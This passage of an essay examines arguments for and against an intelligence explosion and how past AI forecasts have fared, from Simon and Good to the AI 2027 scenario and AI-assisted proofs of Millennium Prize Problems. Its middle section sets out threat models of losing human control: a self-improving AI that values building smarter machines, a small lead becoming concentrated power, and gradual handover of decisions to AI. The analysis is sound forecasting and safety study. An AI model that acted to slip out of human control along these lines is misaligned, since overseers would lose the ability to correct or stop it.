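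Thorstad supported the claim about linear gains by citing a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In chess, exponential growth in computing power had raised ratings by a roughly constant amount each year. But chess ratings are a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had noticed this problem of scale. It means that neither side can settle the argument by the shape of a graph of test scores, and that the useful measure is how much more research a better system can do.

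Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is harder to answer. The comparison between Turing and an average person comes from one moment, when computer science was new and many easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that returns will stay high through generations of self-improvement. Thorstad also noted that many people may have been more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers, so the example does not connect intelligence with design ability. Chalmers could drop intelligence and refer only to design ability, as his more general argument allows. But the computers Turing designed could not design anything, and he may have been far better at design than an average person.

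Thorstad made similar objections to Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the speed of an AI's progress equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom expected the difficulty to stay low for a while. He suggested, for example, that an AI could quickly gain a great deal by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepted that such improvements were plausible but saw no reason to think that they would add up to superintelligence. He noted that humanity already has the library's contents and has made only limited progress with them.

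The later estimates of r partly meet his demand for evidence. If the return on AI research is close to 1, it is not extraordinary to claim that r is slightly above 1. But these estimates cover only a few years of progress, and the hypothesis he attacked requires returns to stay high while AI improves by many orders of magnitude, which no measurement of past research can show. His case is therefore strong against an explosion that continues until machines are vastly superhuman, but much weaker against one that fits five or ten years of progress into a single year.

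### AI as normal technology

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor doubt that even rapid progress in AI would cause a sudden break in society. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they considered normal even though both changed the world. By "normal" they meant that AI would spread through the economy over decades, that people and institutions would shape its effects, and that it would remain a tool under human control.

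They distinguished between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and their workers' jobs around them, which took decades. Hospitals, courts and banks have further reasons to move slowly, because mistakes there are serious and the law requires caution.

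Recent evidence gives this view some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years, and on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. AI had improved greatly in the three years before the survey, so a large gain in ability does not immediately produce an equally large effect on most businesses.

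The view is much less convincing as an objection to an explosion in AI research itself, because an AI company can use its own models without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. According to the same paper, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that can reorganise its work this quickly may complete many rounds of improvement before most other firms have changed anything.

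Sufficiently capable AI might also spread faster than electricity did. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to use electric motors, but an AI that could do an engineer's job could help redesign the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that regulators, customers and managers would still need time to trust it. That objection is strong where the law requires human approval, but weaker for new companies that rely on AI from the start, because they have no old habits to change.

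Narayanan and Kapoor argued that intelligence alone does not give a machine power over people, and that people can limit what AI systems are allowed to do. They expected supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. This seems reasonable if the systems improve slowly enough for supervisors to learn from mistakes. But if several generations arrived in a year, each could make the previous safeguards out of date before anyone had tested them properly. Their confidence about control therefore depends partly on progress being slow, which believers in an intelligence explosion dispute.

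### Three breaks that need not come together

An explosion in AI research, a transformation of the economy, and a loss of human control could each happen without the others, though people who talk about a singularity often assume that the first would bring the other two.

| Break | What people would notice | What could prevent it even if AI automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| In AI capability | Years of progress within months | A shortage of experiments, computers or data |
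| In the economy | Output growing several times as fast as before | Slow adoption, or AI that stays poor at most jobs |
| In human control | Nobody can stop or redirect the most powerful AI | Effective limits on what AI can do, or other AI systems that keep it in check |

Cunningham and colleagues explain how self-improving AI could speed up progress in some areas but not others. To improve its own software, AI needs certain abilities, such as programming and designing efficient algorithms. The economy also depends on many other abilities, such as negotiating, managing people and carrying out work that is hard to check, which self-improvement need not strengthen. AI could then solve old problems in mathematics and discover new materials while making slow progress in messier work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but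 add that it could become broad if, say, the AI discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

The economy could also change dramatically without an explosion, if AI steadily learned to do most jobs but never improved itself.

Human control depends on who has the AI and how capable it is. Cunningham and colleagues warn that in a rapid acceleration, a small technical lead could become a large lead in power over other companies and governments. People might still control the most capable AI, but only a few of them would. Rapid progress would also leave less time to find and correct AI systems that pursue the wrong aims, and laws and democratic procedures might lag behind.

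Chalmers thought that much depends on the first AI+. If it strongly valued the creation of more intelligent machines, an explosion might be impossible to prevent. If other systems of similar ability already existed, they might be able to keep it under control. He also thought that an AI that answers questions or carries out specified tasks, but has no goals of its own, could be far more intelligent than people without taking control from them. He doubted that this would last, because someone would eventually build a machine with goals of its own.

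People could also lose control slowly, without any feedback loop, and the loss could be as complete as a sudden one. If governments and companies left more and more decisions to AI because its decisions were better, after some decades nobody might understand the system well enough to take back control.

### Whether any single moment would be the threshold

The formula has an exact threshold at r = 1, but nobody would notice when AI research crossed it. The first five doublings take 15 months with an r of 1.2 and 27 months with an r of 0.8. Buying more computers or hiring better researchers could easily cause a difference of that size. Tadepalli's estimate of r, which runs from 0.45 to 2.52, would have to be far more precise to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

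AI being able to do every research task is not a clear threshold either, because research speeds up throughout the approach to it. If each doubling of the time horizon leaves people with 40% of their previous work, their share falls from 100% to 40%, then to 16%, 6% and 3%. An explosion could be well under way before the share reaches zero. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) might still be years away by then, since it also includes physical work. Forecasts of HLMI therefore don't predict when a break would occur, which could be earlier, later or never.

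Even hyperbolic growth has no point at which ordinary progress ends and an explosion begins. At r = 1.2, every doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, from the start of the curve. The only special date is when the curve reaches infinity, which physical limits rule out. People could still look back and choose a year when change became too fast for them to follow, but a programmer at an AI company and a nurse in a small town would probably choose different years.

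Loss of control is the best candidate for a real threshold, because once people lose the ability to change the direction of AI development, they may never regain it. But they would know for certain that they had lost it only when they tried to stop an AI and failed, which might be long after the loss.

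## How earlier predictions turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for 2070 yet, but people have been predicting human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. Other forecasters have predicted when AI would reach narrower goals, such as winning a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, and some of those forecasts can already be checked. Most early forecasts of general AI gave dates that were far too soon, while many recent forecasts of particular abilities gave dates that were too late.

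### The first generation of AI researchers

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Lists of old predictions such as *Timeline of AI timelines* date this to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and no such machine existed in either year.

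Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate how extreme Simon was. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. A person can keep a job that a machine does better if the machine is even more valuable doing other work. This makes his employment forecast less extreme, but he still claimed that machines would be able to do any work, which is close to the modern definition of HLMI.

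Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the prediction. I. J. Good moved his forecast later over time. In 1962, he guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970, he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

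In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but this famous quote is probably false. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found enough errors in the article to doubt the quote, including a reference to "Ronald" Turing. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

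Muehlhauser places the peak of early optimism about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, which were commercial programs for narrow tasks. The common complaint that researchers have repeatedly predicted that human-level AI was near is therefore based largely on predictions from one generation, which had very little experience of how hard the problem was.

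Even then, the best-known optimists were not typical. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field on when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level.

| Answer | Share of respondents | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | Wrong by 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | Wrong by 2022, on most definitions |
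| In more than 50 years | 42% | Could still be right |

Grace (2015) noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of these predictions had not yet failed. The share is now about two fifths, still a much better record than Simon's or Good's. The respondents also gave their views on the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

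### Whether AI is always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 257 predictions gathered by the Singularity Institute, 95 of which gave a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The two then compared 62 predictions that they took to be from experts with 33 from other people.

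In the expert group, 34% of the predicted dates were 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% in the other group. Fifteen predictions that had already failed clustered similarly. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their career.

They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which does not support the theory.

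Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and other people was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Good therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

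Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation. The cluster remained, but this time the groups differed. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of predictions from researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% of those from futurists and 27% of those from other AI researchers, compared with 36% across all the groups.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, which omits duplicates, survey results and biased samples, adds some missing predictions, and contains 65 in total. All six predictions made before 1980 put AI less than the median of 30 years away, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Later predictions looked about equally far ahead whether people made them before or after 2000. Forecasters' ages had almost no connection with the dates they predicted.

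AI Impacts also found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. People with startling forecasts have more reason to announce them, which is a reason to trust surveys somewhat more than interviews with company leaders. However, the AI Impacts comparison involved few people and rough categories.

Failed forecasts of human-level AI are weaker evidence of over-optimism than they seem, because until such AI exists, only forecasts that were too early can fail. Suppose 81 people each choose a different year from 2000 to 2080, and the AI arrives in 2040, the middle of that range. By the end of 2026, 27 of them have been proved too early and none too late. The group looks far too optimistic, even though its average guess is exactly right. In the cleaned dataset, the median date by which people thought AI more likely than not was 2037, so many of those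 dates have not yet passed.

Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the forecasts in a related collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. These forecasts are not dozens of independent predictions.

The joke also fits recent forecasts badly. Researchers in AI Impacts' surveys predicted in 2022 that HLMI was 37 years away, and in 2023 that it was 24 years away, so they were not simply repeating the same comfortably distant forecast.

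### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's grades

In 1993, Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. He also wrote that people would have the technological means to create it within thirty years, or by 2023. Nobody had created it by then, but people may already have had the means, depending on how much today's methods still lack.

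If superhuman AI arrives by 2030, the window Vinge predicted will be one of the best long-range forecasts in the field, though it would be only one success, and he gave no probabilities. His suspicion that enhancing people would be much easier than building a superhuman AI from scratch has fared worse, since AI has advanced much faster than any technology for improving human brains.

Kurzweil has made enough predictions to calculate a success rate, but the rate depends heavily on who grades them. In 2010, he reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong later recruited volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and they judged fewer than half true or mostly true. In a similar exercise for 2019, graders judged about a quarter true or mostly true. Many of the predictions concern how widely people would use a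 technology, so a generous grader can count one as correct if the product exists, even if few people own it.

Volunteers graded Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions as less accurate than his ten-year ones. That is a reason for caution about his date of 2045 for the singularity, which he set forty years ahead. But his main forecast could still be right despite a poor record on details. His date of 2029 for human-level AI once looked extreme, and some specialists now predict slightly earlier dates.

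### Milestones that AI has already reached

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 also predicted when 39 narrower milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve them within a year if it chose to. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined forecast gave 33 of the milestones at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

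Researchers expected six tasks to take AI until after 2033, including solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, and proving theorems good enough for leading journals. AI solved its first Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, at least seven years earlier than they expected.

In the more recent surveys, researchers gave later dates for 15 of 18 milestones that the survey first included in 2016. The organisers kept every old milestone on the list, even if they thought AI had already reached it, so some respondents may have been giving future dates for milestones that others considered already reached. This makes it hard to score the survey's predictions as a whole.

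The 2022 persuasion tournament is easier to score because its organisers set the questions and the rules for resolving them in advance. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the outcomes that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
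|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in mathematics by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they are not independent. All four depended on language models improving unusually fast, so a forecaster who was wrong about that would have been wrong about all four.

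The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So their mistake about AI did not come from a general tendency to underestimate technology. Most individuals in the tournament also did worse than a simple program that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

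### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, when the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports their answers.

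| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

For 2040, the most confident tenth of experts gave at least 95% and the least confident tenth gave 10% or less. Sceptics said that olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. They added that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one, perhaps within a year and a half.

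According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow break down. The search took 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof in the programming language Lean. The result came only about two months later than Hassabis had predicted, although a rival company produced it.

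The second solution came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The company's AI, Claude, found the proof with his guidance. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Neither proof has yet settled the panel's question. Murphy and colleagues specify that the answer is "No" unless the Clay Institute itself reports a solution. If people found the solution with AI's help, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI.

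The institute requires a solution to appear in a suitable publication, wait at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains. Because of this rule, Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. AI solved two of the problems in 2026, but the answer for 2027 will still be "No" unless the institute reports a solution before its waiting period ends.

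OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses an outside force acting on the fluid. The official problem allows this, but Scientific American reports that some mathematicians may regard it as a loophole. The institute has no such difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis.

The experts' low figures for 2027 and 2030 may therefore reflect the rules as well as doubts about AI, but the rules cannot explain everything. A straight line between the medians for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in mid-2038. The institute took more than seven years to recognise the solution of the Poincaré conjecture. If every expert had allowed seven years for recognition, they would still have expected the proof itself in about mid-2031, nearly five years after AI found one.

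Other forecasts were also too late. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the question requires a paper in a peer-reviewed journal. Several panel members had doubted that AI could solve a Millennium problem because it solved fewer than 10% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. A year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

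### AI 2027 marked by its own authors

By contrast, the scenario in *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, they had raised their estimate to about 75% based on preliminary data. They thought most of the scenario's descriptions of how people would use AI were on schedule.

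The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in the scenario's intended model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in its published curve, which contained an error.

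The overall percentage depends on how the authors combine such results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the separate predictions gave 75%. They preferred the lower figures, which count against their own scenario, and published their scoring so that others could check it. Judgements about whether a description is on schedule are more vulnerable to bias because the same people wrote and scored the descriptions.

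In the scenario, AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives about August 2027 to December 2028:

April 2025 + (1.75 years ÷ 0.75) ≈ August 2027

April 2025 + (2.75 years ÷ 0.75) ≈ December 2028

In February, the authors expected growth in computing and staff to slow, which moved their version of the 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The scenario was faster than the authors' own median forecasts, so progress at 65% or 75% of its pace is less of a failure than it sounds.

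### What the record implies for 2070

Simon and Good were too optimistic about when machines would be able to do everything. The clearest recent underestimates of AI progress concern mathematics and tests with definite answers, which are also the easiest kinds of work to train AI on. These underestimates don't by themselves justify moving current dates for general AI earlier. To become general, AI must gain every ability it still lacks, and that could happen late even if AI passes almost every test early.

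The history of computer chess is a reason not to read too much into one success. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess would understand the core of human intelligence. Computers mastered chess, but general intelligence did not follow. The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the companies that produced the new proofs use similar models for programming, writing and research. Even so, the panel's median forecasts were that in 2030, 50% of its members would still consider physical work a serious weakness of AI, and 55% would say the same of its ability to monitor its own thinking and keep learning.

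Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between "grind", which is progress that comes from more work and money, and insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis. Because it had been open for so long, they thought a proof was probably not close, but AI found one 14 years later. This shows that enough computing can sometimes produce what looks like insight, though the same approach may not supply whatever general AI still lacks. Mathematicians knew exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to establish, and nobody has an equally exact description of the missing parts of general AI.

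OpenAI's agents also relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years.

People become good at forecasting when they make many similar predictions and quickly learn which were right. Forecasters of benchmark scores now get this feedback, but nobody gets it for general AI. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled short-range questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks, so it could not be used to judge whose long-range forecasts deserved more trust.

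Past errors give some idea of how wide a forecast's range should be. Simon's computer chess champion took four times as long as he predicted. The panel's proof, after allowing for the institute's delay, took about a sixth of the time the median expert expected. In 2023, surveyed researchers put HLMI 24 years away. Multiplying that wait by four would put it in 2119, and dividing it by six would put it in 2027. These two errors are among the more extreme, and neither came from a forecast of HLMI, but even a factor of two in each direction gives a range from 2035 to 2071.
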